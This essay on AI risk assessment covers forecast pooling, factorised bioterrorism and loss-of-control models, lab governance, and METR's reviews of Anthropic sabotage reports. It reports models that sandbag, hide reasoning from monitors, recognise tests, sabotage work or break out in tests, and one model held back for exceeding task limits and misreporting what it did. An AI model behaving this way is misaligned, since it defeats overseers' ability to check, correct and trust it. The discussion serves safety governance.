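The arithmetic mean hardly changes when the most sceptical person becomes ten times more sceptical, but it is very sensitive to the most worried person's forecast. The geometric mean responds equally to proportional changes in either person's forecast, and a single forecast of zero makes it zero. The median is unaffected by how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are, which helps if those forecasts are mistakes but not if one comes from the only person who has noticed something.

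None of these rules is always best. If a company believes that exactly one of the three forecasters is right and has no idea which, the arithmetic mean is the correct probability. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are making rough estimates of the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. A company with a limit of 0.2% would be over it using the arithmetic mean and under it using the geometric mean, so it should choose the rule before it sees the forecasts.

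### Splitting a risk into factors

Pooling can also hide a disagreement between people who give the same number. For example, two assessors might reach the same estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic started on purpose by multiplying different values for the number of people able to try, the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, and the chance that an attempt spreads.

| | Assessor A | Assessor B |
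|---|---|---|
| People able to try | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Yearly chance that each tries | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that an attempt spreads | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly risk today | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Yearly risk if AI adds 100,000 capable people | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Yearly risk if safeguards limit the addition to 10,000 | 0.22% | 0.4% |

A and B give the same estimate of today's risk, but for different reasons. A thinks many people could attack but very few want to, while B thinks the main obstacle is ability. If AI gives another 100,000 people the ability to attack, and they are as likely to try as those who already have it, A's estimate doubles and B's rises elevenfold. The safeguards in the last row remove ten times as much risk in B's view as in A's. Evidence about how many capable people want to cause an epidemic would help the company decide between the two views, but another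 virology test would not.

Splitting a risk into factors can also distort the result if the company averages each factor separately. The arithmetic means of A's and B's first two factors are 55,000 people and a chance of 5.5 in 10 million. Multiplying these by 20% gives a yearly risk of about 0.6%, three times either assessor's own estimate. Geometric means avoid this and give 0.2%. Alternatively, the company can calculate each assessor's total before combining them.

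Splitting an estimate into more factors does not always improve it. Murray and colleagues point out that narrow questions are easier to answer and can show which step deserves a test or a safeguard. However, experts who estimate separate steps may each imagine a different attack, so their combined answers may describe an attack that could not happen. A detailed model can also leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in an overall estimate.

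The researchers have applied this approach mainly to cyberattacks. One critic suspected that asking security experts directly about the yearly risk would be more accurate. Jakub Krys replied that detailed questions had worked better in his team's workshops, but he treated whether the answers could be combined reliably as a separate question.

### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applies this approach to epidemics that individuals or groups of up to five people might start without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The model multiplies six parameters:

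1. the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
2. the share who could succeed in a laboratory
3. the share who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside it, such as detection
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths
6. the number of deaths if it does

The first five give the yearly chance of an epidemic, and the sixth converts it into expected deaths. Righetti estimates the risk without AI assistance, then supposes that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to succeed in a demanding laboratory trial and helps people write satisfactory attack plans. This scenario does not describe the models tested in the Active Site trial, which found no gain that large.

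Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model in the spring of 2025. Righetti chose specialists with differing published views. The reviewers gave a range for each parameter, saw the overall estimate their answers implied, and could give a different one if they thought the model was missing something. They then read a summary of one another's estimates and reasons, and could revise their own.

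| Median estimate (90% range) | Yearly chance without AI | Yearly chance with AI | Expected yearly deaths, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 2,000 and 14,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 and 8,000 |
| The six specialists | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 and 7,000 |

In Righetti's scenario, the number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly risk rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people have less training than biologists with doctorates, and he thinks they are less likely to try. He also assumes that better odds of success would double the share of people who try, which partly offsets this. A company that looked only at laboratory results would miss both effects.

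Although the medians are close, individual reviewers disagreed, and in several cases two reviewers gave ranges for the same parameter that did not overlap. The reviewers had also read a draft with Righetti's estimates before giving their own, which probably pulled their answers towards his, a trade-off he acknowledges. Participants in the institute's earlier survey of 68 specialists and forecasters, which also informed his model, did not see his estimates first.

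A company can also be misled if it reads pooled figures as one person's opinion. The specialists' median estimate of the risk tripled with AI, while their median expected deaths rose by only 40%. Dividing deaths by risk would suggest that AI halves the size of an epidemic, from 2.5 million deaths to about 1.2 million. But each median can come from a different person, so possibly none of the specialists believed this.

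### Can loss of control be split up this way?

Murray and colleagues also intend their method to cover loss of control, but they note that this risk has no comparable baseline. An assessor can estimate how likely a biological attack would be without AI and then how much AI adds, but for an AI escaping human control, every factor has to come from tests, theory or a short list of incidents.

Carlsmith's six-step argument is one attempt to divide the problem. A group of superforecasters later worked through the same steps and put the overall chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 1%, compared with Carlsmith's original 5%. They gave only a 5% chance that harmful power-seeking would grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity, where Carlsmith had given 40%. Both sides can see from this comparison that they should argue about whether people could stop a misbehaving AI in time.

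The way assessors break a risk into steps can also influence their estimate. Multiplying the probabilities of a series of things that must go wrong tends to make disaster look unlikely. Assessors could instead list six things that must go right for people to stay in control. If each had a 90% chance, and none affected the others, the chance of all six would be only 53%. A company could ask assessors to estimate the risk both ways and explain any difference.

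In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) break the risk into factors that evaluators can test now. They measure a model's misaligned motives, its ability to cause harm and its ability to evade monitoring, then multiply the three results. Across 13 models, the combined score correlated strongly (0.84) with how often the models failed in contained simulations. The score can help a company compare models, but it is not the probability that people will lose control.

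Turning such factors into a probability would require knowing how they depend on one another. If a bad motive, a harmful ability and a gap in monitoring each occur in 10% of situations and are independent, all three will coincide in 0.1% of situations. If they always occur together, the figure is 10%, a hundred times higher. They could well be related, because a model might misbehave only when it has found a gap in the monitoring. Biological misuse raises a milder form of the same problem, because people may be more likely to attempt an attack if they expect to succeed.

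Test results are also difficult to convert into real-world rates. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that assessors cannot work out the risk per attempt from a failure rate measured with one limit on the number of steps. For example, a model with a 1% chance of breaking out per attempt would break out in about 10% of tests that allowed ten attempts and 63% of tests that allowed a hundred. Before using a rate like Mythos 5.2's 3.1% in a risk model, an assessor would need to know how many chances the model had in each scenario and how many it would have in real use.

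### The objection that numbers give false precision

Righetti's estimate of 1.05% has a range whose top is 85 times its bottom. An executive who remembers only the 1.05% will think the company knows far more than it does. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that analysts with so little evidence do not have to express their uncertainty as a probability and should consider other tools.

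*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible outcomes, and that many harms from advanced AI may be ones nobody has imagined. It proposes that people systematically invent plausible catastrophes before analysts estimate probabilities and losses. This would lengthen the list without completing it. The objection remains stronger for loss of control than for a well-defined route to a biological attack.

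Avoiding numbers does not remove the uncertainty, however, and it makes mistakes harder to find. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasoning behind them, and sent all 12 to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three false ones. This was only one person, in a field with plenty of past cases, and an expert on loss of control would have less to check a number against. But even a good reviewer would struggle to catch a false "unlikely", because the word is compatible with so many probabilities.

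A company can reduce false precision by publishing ranges, the individual estimates behind them and the rule it used to combine them. For loss of control, it could give numbers only for the steps it has tested and describe the others in words, without multiplying everything into a total. Readers can enter their own figures in the online version of Righetti's model, so a critic who rejects his answer can see which assumption would have to change.

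## Inside the company: membership, assigned critics and the power to decide

A company can consult people with very different views, record their estimates and combine them by a sensible rule, but its chief executive can still ignore the result. Those views affect a decision only if someone with the power to change it has a reason to consider them.

An employee can influence a risk assessment by writing it, criticising a draft, advising on the decision, making the decision or appealing against it. A biologist who drafts the chapter on weapons may shape the executives' thinking more than a director who reads it in an hour, but only the director can vote to stop the release.

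### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each new model and recommends what the company should do. OpenAI promises in its April 2025 rules that the group will provide "a diversity of perspectives" but does not say which ones. The members are company leaders from different functions. OpenAI reserves no seat for a biologist, an alignment researcher or an outsider, so the range of views depends on whom the leadership picks.

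"Leadership" here means the chief executive or a delegate, who appoints the chair and the members. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed. OpenAI reasons that rotation brings in fresh perspectives and reappointment preserves experience. But members who want to stay need yearly approval from the executives whose plans they review. A member who has objected to three releases might well keep her seat, but she can't be sure of that when deciding whether to object to a fourth. Judges on Germany's constitutional court serve a single twelve-year term, which removes this pressure. A company is unlikely to want terms that long, but it could set terms of two or three years and rule out reappointment.

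The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a majority cannot outvote the chair. The group must give leadership its reasons along with its recommendation, but the rules do not require it to pass on dissenting opinions. If seven members split four to three, the chief executive might receive a confident recommendation without learning how divided the group was.

OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group, which the company says has no power to "filibuster". This makes sense in an emergency, such as when someone has to shut down a model at once, but the same rule applies when executives want to release one. A narrower rule could let executives add restrictions on their own and require them to wait for the group's advice before relaxing any. The board can reverse a decision, but it first has to learn that there is a reason to dispute it.

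The group may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. OpenAI notes that these people might know a field such as biology deeply without being AI experts, and it treats their opinion as one part of the evidence. Consulting them is reasonable because a virologist can judge a model's answers without knowing how engineers trained it, though she would need help to tell whether a poor answer was a sign of sandbagging. But the group decides whether to ask, and members who do not realise that they are missing something have no reason to consult the person who could tell them. OpenAI could avoid this by requiring an outside opinion whenever biological tests give an unclear result.

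### How OpenAI's rules have changed

Under the first version of the framework, which OpenAI (2023) adopted in December 2023, leadership consulted the board before appointing members of the group. The 2025 version leaves this out. The loss may be small in practice, because consultation did not give the board a veto and directors usually hear about important appointments anyway.

Another change, to how the board gets information, probably matters more. In 2023, the preparedness team had to send a monthly report to the advisory group, the leadership and the board, and directors were to receive documents without having to ask. The current rules give the board's safety committee "visibility into processes" and the right to demand reports, but a director needs to suspect a problem before asking for a report.

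The preparedness team was also responsible for looking for kinds of catastrophe that OpenAI had not yet thought of and arguing for adding them to the framework. Constantin objects that after the reorganisation in the summer of 2026 "no single team now holds the whole picture". OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. If the work is now split by subject, the advisory group becomes one of the few places where an alignment researcher could question a biologist's low score, so its membership matters more than before.

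The governance framework of May 2026 did little to change who decides. OpenAI (2026) called the older framework the foundation of its approach when it announced the new one, which refers readers to the 2025 rules for details of how the company decides on releases. Under the new framework, OpenAI "may" seek outside expertise. More people are involved in revising the document, since the security, compliance and legal chiefs can all propose changes and the legal department runs the process. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee risk for the purposes of European law. These people add professional variety, but a lawyer checking whether a procedure meets the law is unlikely to notice that a virology test is too easy.

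OpenAI has been rewriting its older Preparedness Framework since August 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. In November, OpenAI wrote that determinations about a model "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the board's committee. The rewrite gives OpenAI a chance to require that review, at least for large training runs.

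OpenAI also planned to seek outside advice from a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners (Coulton, 2025). The council could point out things OpenAI's own engineers have missed, but it would cover only one kind of risk and have no vote.

Safety concerns can still prevail under these arrangements. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and for telling users accurately what it had done. It was less prone than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and those qualities. Because OpenAI gave up a product, the decision is better evidence that safety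 concerns can prevail than a written promise is. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew whether anyone senior had wanted to release the model and lost the argument.

### Anthropic's drafters, critics and executives

Under the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic asks the staff who review a draft Risk Report to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive this criticism with the report.

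After approving the report, the executives send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose some of its directors. They include the internal criticism, so directors and trustees can read objections that the executives rejected. OpenAI's published rules contain no equivalent requirement. The drawback is that customers may already be using the model by the time a director reads a rejected objection and finds it convincing.

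| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the evidence | Staff run the tests and the Safety Advisory Group interprets them | In-house specialists draft a Risk Report |
| Who criticises the assessment | The advisory group, with outside experts if it wants them | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
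| What the board can do | Demand reports and reverse decisions | Read the report and the internal criticism, and in one case withhold approval |

Anthropic might justify going ahead with a risky model on the grounds that other developers' models have already created most of the danger. If this argument plays a major role, the exception in the last row applies, and the board and the trust must both approve the report. An extra check makes sense here because every company in a race can make the same argument about its rivals. But somebody still has to judge whether the role is "major", and Anthropic leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also one of the two people making the decision.

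In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust regular briefings and the power to request an outside review. In July, it limited which employees see the unredacted Risk Report. All staff with ordinary clearance used to receive it, but Anthropic now promises it to at least 200 people and gives the others a lightly redacted copy, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the evidence. Two hundred readers are still far more than a committee would have. Whether they bring a range of views depends on how Anthropic selects them, since managers who pick people they trust may well pick people who think as they do.

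The February 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also left the decision to senior insiders, and none reserved a place for someone who disagreed. Google DeepMind named internal councils, including one on the safety of highly capable AI, that could review whether the safeguards were adequate. Meta described a leadership team that could approve a model, ask for more tests or demand more safeguards. At Microsoft, executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, received a written recommendation and made the final decision.

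### Critics by appointment and critics by conviction

A company can make sure it hears objections by assigning someone to raise them. Anthropic has had an Alignment Stress-Testing team since January 2024, when Evan Hubinger announced it. The team looks for ways the company's methods for aligning models, and its tests of them, could fail. It conducted an internal review of Bowman and colleagues' 2025 pilot report on sabotage. The reviewers accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the argument, and Anthropic published their review with the report.

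Publishing an internal critic's objections gives her some protection. Executives can overrule her, but they cannot pretend she agreed, and readers can see which of her points they answered. She is still an employee, however, and her bonus and shares may depend on the company's success.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that organisations can get the benefits of dissent by appointing a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the group's view. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared groups with a real dissenter to groups with one of three kinds of devil's advocate. The other members did not know what the first kind really thought, but they knew that the second privately agreed with them and that the third believed what she was arguing. The real dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of the three.

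The third comparison is the most troubling for a company, because that advocate was sincere and everybody knew it, yet assigning her the role apparently still weakened her effect. Perhaps people feel no need to answer an objection when they think the speaker would have raised one regardless of the evidence. In a related experiment from the same year, Nemeth, Connell and colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more reasons for what they already believed.

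These were short laboratory sessions, and the researchers counted and rated people's thoughts instead of checking whether a decision was correct. Other experiments are more favourable to appointed critics. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students analyse a company's problems, and those who used a devil's advocate produced better recommendations than those who sought consensus. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again, which may be why organisations tend to seek consensus. Taken together, an appointed critic seems to be better than none, but not as good as someone who really disagrees.

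Anthropic's stress-testers fall somewhere between the two. They criticise because it is their job, but a person who chooses that job probably has real doubts, and Hubinger certainly does. A company could go further in this direction by asking staff privately, before a review, how high they think the risk is. It could then offer the people furthest from the draft's conclusion, in either direction, a few weeks and full access to the evidence to make their case. The company would know who disagreed, and those people would be arguing for what they believed.

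The critics' expertise would still have to match the question. Alignment researchers who may be excellent critics of a chapter on sabotage may be poor critics of one on viruses. For the chapter on viruses, Andersen's complaint about blocked genome comparisons would be more useful than another theory of deception.

### Team B, or critics chosen for their conclusions

Choosing critics for their sincere beliefs has its own danger, as American intelligence officials learned in 1976. Some of the president's advisers thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. They had grounds to think so, because in the 1960s the agency had predicted too few Soviet long-range missiles. The CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outside experts examine the secret evidence and write a competing assessment.

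Two of the three outside panels dealt with technical questions, the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of Soviet air defences. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", considered what the Soviet leaders wanted. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired it, and the organisers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did.

The panel made some fair criticisms. It accused the CIA of mirror-imaging (assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did) and of counting weapons without asking what they were for. A group of like-minded analysts could easily share these mistakes. But the panel's own forecasts were poor. Anne Hessing Cahn (1993) recounts in *Team B* that the panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it actually had 235. The panel also found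 no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, yet suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one.

An alignment researcher assessing loss of control makes an argument like the one about submarines when she sees a low score and suspects the model of hiding its ability. Both arguments treat missing evidence as a possible sign of danger. The suspicion is reasonable in both cases, since submarine hunters and deceptive models have cause to conceal what they can do. It becomes a problem when no result could count against it. The researcher should say what score would change her mind before she reruns the questions with test recognition suppressed.

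I think the evidence on Team B supports a lesson about how the organisers chose the panel. Critics often draw the broader conclusion that the CIA should have left its analysts alone.

The Senate's intelligence committee found in 1978 that Team B's members represented only one part of the range of outside opinion. A second panel of people who thought the CIA was too gloomy would have been just as sincere and might have been closer to the truth. A CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's forecasts from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Team B had pushed against the CIA's earlier underestimates of Soviet forces after the agency had begun to overestimate them.

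An AI company could repeat this mistake in either direction. Because everyone underestimated AI's progress on the Virology Capabilities Test, it might recruit only critics who expect more danger, or it might recruit only sceptics because nearly everyone overestimated the novices in the Active Site trial. Past errors are a reason to look for critics on one side, but the company also needs some from the other side because the next error may not resemble the last.

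### How staff can object

Most employees sit on no panel but may still notice problems. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its scaling policy, anonymously if they wish. They can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer, and a director receives any complaint about the officer's conduct. The board gets a quarterly summary, including complaints the company did not uphold. In early 2026, Anthropic added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help people who are unsure and do not want to accuse a colleague.

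Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. OpenAI dropped such terms for departing employees in 2024, after reports that people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned.

At OpenAI, any employee can raise concerns about breaches of the 2025 framework or about how the company carries it out. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. These summaries are useful because employees can hardly object to reasoning they haven't seen.

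These channels work better for someone who thinks the company has broken a rule than for someone who thinks it followed every rule and reached the wrong conclusion. If a virologist believes a risk rated "low" should have been rated "moderate", nobody has done anything improper, so an investigator would have no grounds to uphold a complaint.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure for this second kind of complaint. An employee who disagrees with a technical decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A small panel, with one member chosen from names the employee suggests, reviews it. A senior manager then has to respond, and the employee can appeal. An AI company could copy this with little effort and attach unresolved opinions to the report that goes to the board. The procedure would be slow for a release decision, but Anthropic's Risk Reports come out months apart,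 which leaves time to settle a disagreement before the next one.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

Employees who cannot change a decision can resign. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so he had no stake in the company's value.

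Coxon objected to the race between AI companies and did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its rules, so a channel for reporting breaches would have been no use to him. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he feared what it would do as the pressure increased. He also proposed more coordination between companies and perhaps a temporary halt to improving models' abilities.

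International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes his comparison of his two employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed how much is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they have to get there first. This is one man's impression after a short stay, but if he is right, Anthropic's staff largely agree about the danger, and a reviewer who wanted a different viewpoint there should look for someone who doubts that racing is the right response.

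*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a reply to Coxon, the departing critic, from Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. Hubinger said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He added that current models do not threaten human extinction and that the company was trying its best. An employee who can say this in public and keep his job has real freedom to dissent. But his statement also shows how little dissent may change, since he and Coxon agreed on the danger and the work continued.

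David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). California's lawsuit, filed in November, similarly alleges that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", ITPro reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegation, and OpenAI can point to its decision to hold back the GPT-6.1 Astra model in September as evidence against it.

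### Whether to stay

In *If You Prioritize Safety, Leave Frontier AI Companies*, an essay published on 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made the general case for leaving. A worried employee might agree for several reasons. Her skill may speed up the work she fears, and her presence may reassure the public more than it should. Once she has left, she can speak without asking anyone's permission, and her income no longer depends on believing that the company is careful.

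The case for staying at the company is that insiders can notice problems, such as a switched-off filter or a leaking test environment, that outsiders may not hear about until months later. If a worried employee leaves, the company will probably replace her, perhaps with someone who worries less. Hubinger evidently thinks he can do more from inside, despite his high estimate of the danger.

The case for leaving depends largely on the job. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure removed no safety reviewer and may have slowed Anthropic very slightly. Robinson wrote OpenAI's public documents on the risks of its models, and his departure left them with one fewer critical reader. Advice to leave is therefore easier to defend for a pretraining researcher than for a safeguards reviewer. The reviewer could ask whether her objections in the past year changed a release, a threshold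 or even the wording of a report. If they never did, the company would lose little if she left, and she is free to be more useful elsewhere.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how the members who care most about a decline in quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses the people who would have complained most effectively. But he also saw that managers take complaints more seriously when they know the person complaining might leave. A safety team therefore has more influence if its members might resign, but it loses that influence once they have all left.

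When the most worried employees leave a company, its risk estimates can fall even though nobody has learned anything new about the model. Suppose ten employees estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Five say 1%, three say 5% and two say 25%, so the average is 7% and the median is 3%. If the two most worried people resign, the average falls to 2.5% and the median to 1%. The remaining estimates are also closer together, so the company appears to have both a safer model and a stronger consensus.

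Departures can also shift views in the other direction. People who find Anthropic's precautions excessive may move to a company with fewer of them, which leaves Anthropic's staff more worried on average. Several former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Coxon himself moved from one to the other. If people keep sorting themselves this way, each company could hear fewer views even if the industry contains as many as before.

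A company can check for this by keeping individual estimates from each assessment and comparing the answers of people who took part both times. If the panel's median has fallen but none of these people has changed their estimate, the fall is due to who left. The company could also ask people who resign for a last estimate and their reasons, and send both to the board.

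## Independence: outside reviewers and what they found

Safety staff could lose their jobs if they criticize their company, and if they resign they lose access to the evidence. Companies have therefore started letting outsiders read their risk assessments, hoping to find reviewers who know enough and can speak freely.

Whether outsiders can do this depends on their independence, and working outside the company doesn't guarantee it. A virologist who advises the company for a fee and hopes for another contract next year has much the same worry as an employee. A tester whose contract lets the company approve her publications may reach an honest conclusion and be unable to publish it.

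### What a dependent reviewer's approval is worth

Evidence from another industry suggests that it matters who chooses and pays a reviewer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than auditors hired by the factories to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

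The economists introduced these changes together, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. A chimney's emissions are also much easier to recheck than an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, so a reviewer who was too lenient with an AI company would be less likely to be caught.

A dependent reviewer's opinion still carries some information. Suppose readers initially think there is an 80% chance that a company's risk assessment is sound. With the hypothetical approval rates below, they should revise that estimate as follows.

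| | Independent reviewer | Dependent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approving a sound assessment | 95% | 99% |
| Chance of approving a flawed assessment | 20% | 70% |
| Chance that the assessment is sound, if the reviewer approves | 95% | 85% |
| Chance that the assessment is sound, if the reviewer objects | 20% | 12% |

Readers learn little when a reviewer who depends on the company approves its risk assessment, because she would probably have approved a flawed one too. But her objection is stronger evidence of a problem than an independent reviewer's, because she had reasons to keep quiet.

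### When Anthropic has to use outsiders

Anthropic has published unusually detailed rules for external review, in which people outside the company read non-public material and judge the company's risk assessment in writing. Anthropic describes the practice as an experiment, since no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

A review is compulsory only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not tell whether to agree with the conclusions. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the public version leaves out too much.

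Neither condition mentions biology. If a model could replace the world's few specialists in new biological weapons but could not yet automate AI research, Anthropic's rules would not require an outside review, no matter how much of the report was secret. The Trust could still ask for one, publicly or privately.

Anthropic requires reviewers to have experience in testing AI. Read strictly, this would exclude a microbiologist who had never tested a model, even from reviewing a chapter about viruses, but would allow a software engineer who had. Anthropic can divide a report by subject, so it could pair the two, but it does not promise to.

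The rules on independence are stricter. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic says reviewers should have reasons to be candid, and gives the example of avoiding teams that depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. An organisation that got 90% of its income from AI developers would not depend on them entirely, but it would still have a great deal to lose by being candid. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers, which helps because the trustees have no stake in the company's profits.

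Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then, the executives have already approved it, so a critical review usually comes too late to change the decision, though it can embarrass the company or change its next report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust read the report, and that it may later require this.

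Reviewers comment on whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also judge whether Anthropic was right to remove material from the public version. They can't disclose confidential information, but otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it has followed its own procedures. The review would not reveal a mistaken judgement reached by following them.

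### October 2025: METR and the pilot sabotage report

METR had already tried out much of this process on Bowman and colleagues' pilot report about the risk that Claude Opus 4 and similar models would sabotage people's work in ways that led to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team there read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal critics' review, samples from Anthropic's alignment tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. The team could also talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

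METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. For example, it asked whether anyone had seen the model deliberately underperform on a test, or had trained it in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. METR cannot publish the answers. To check them, it asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence that the answers are accurate, but few outside reviewers have been able to question staff privately.

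One of METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic had first told METR that its training put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to leave it out of the written reasoning that evaluators read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible.

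METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic made revisions, the published review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new.

Two of the three significant issues concerned what a model might conceal. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR thought that keeping quiet about a bad motive might be simple enough to need no written reasoning. For similar reasons, METR thought the model might recognise a test without mentioning it, which could make Anthropic's alignment tests less reliable than the company claimed. The third issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning a later model's training data. METR tolerated these gaps largely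 because Opus 4 was not very capable, a reason that gets weaker with each new model.

METR also compared the public and private versions of the report and found the redactions justified. It asked Anthropic to summarise some removed details about how much more capable Opus 4 was than its predecessor, and Anthropic added a description of the evidence it had shared. Readers can't see the removed text, so they need someone like METR to judge whether it matters.

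Anthropic read METR's review before publication, under a confidentiality agreement, and made no changes. METR understood that the purpose was to prevent leaks, not to approve the review's conclusions, but this understanding was informal.

### March and May 2026: agreeing with a conclusion but not the argument

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objection was that the alignment tests might not be sensitive enough. The model might have recognised them as tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested they could have missed more.

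METR acknowledged that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but Anthropic could not have had it when deciding whether to release the model. METR's agreement in March therefore doesn't show that the evidence available in early February was sufficient.

Anthropic revised the report in response to METR, which reviewed both versions and recommends that readers start with its review of the original. This is good practice, because otherwise a company could correct its mistakes before publication and appear never to have made them.

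The most critical review came in May, when METR assessed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

Anthropic relied partly on a survey of employees about their use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because too few people took part, the possible answers were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

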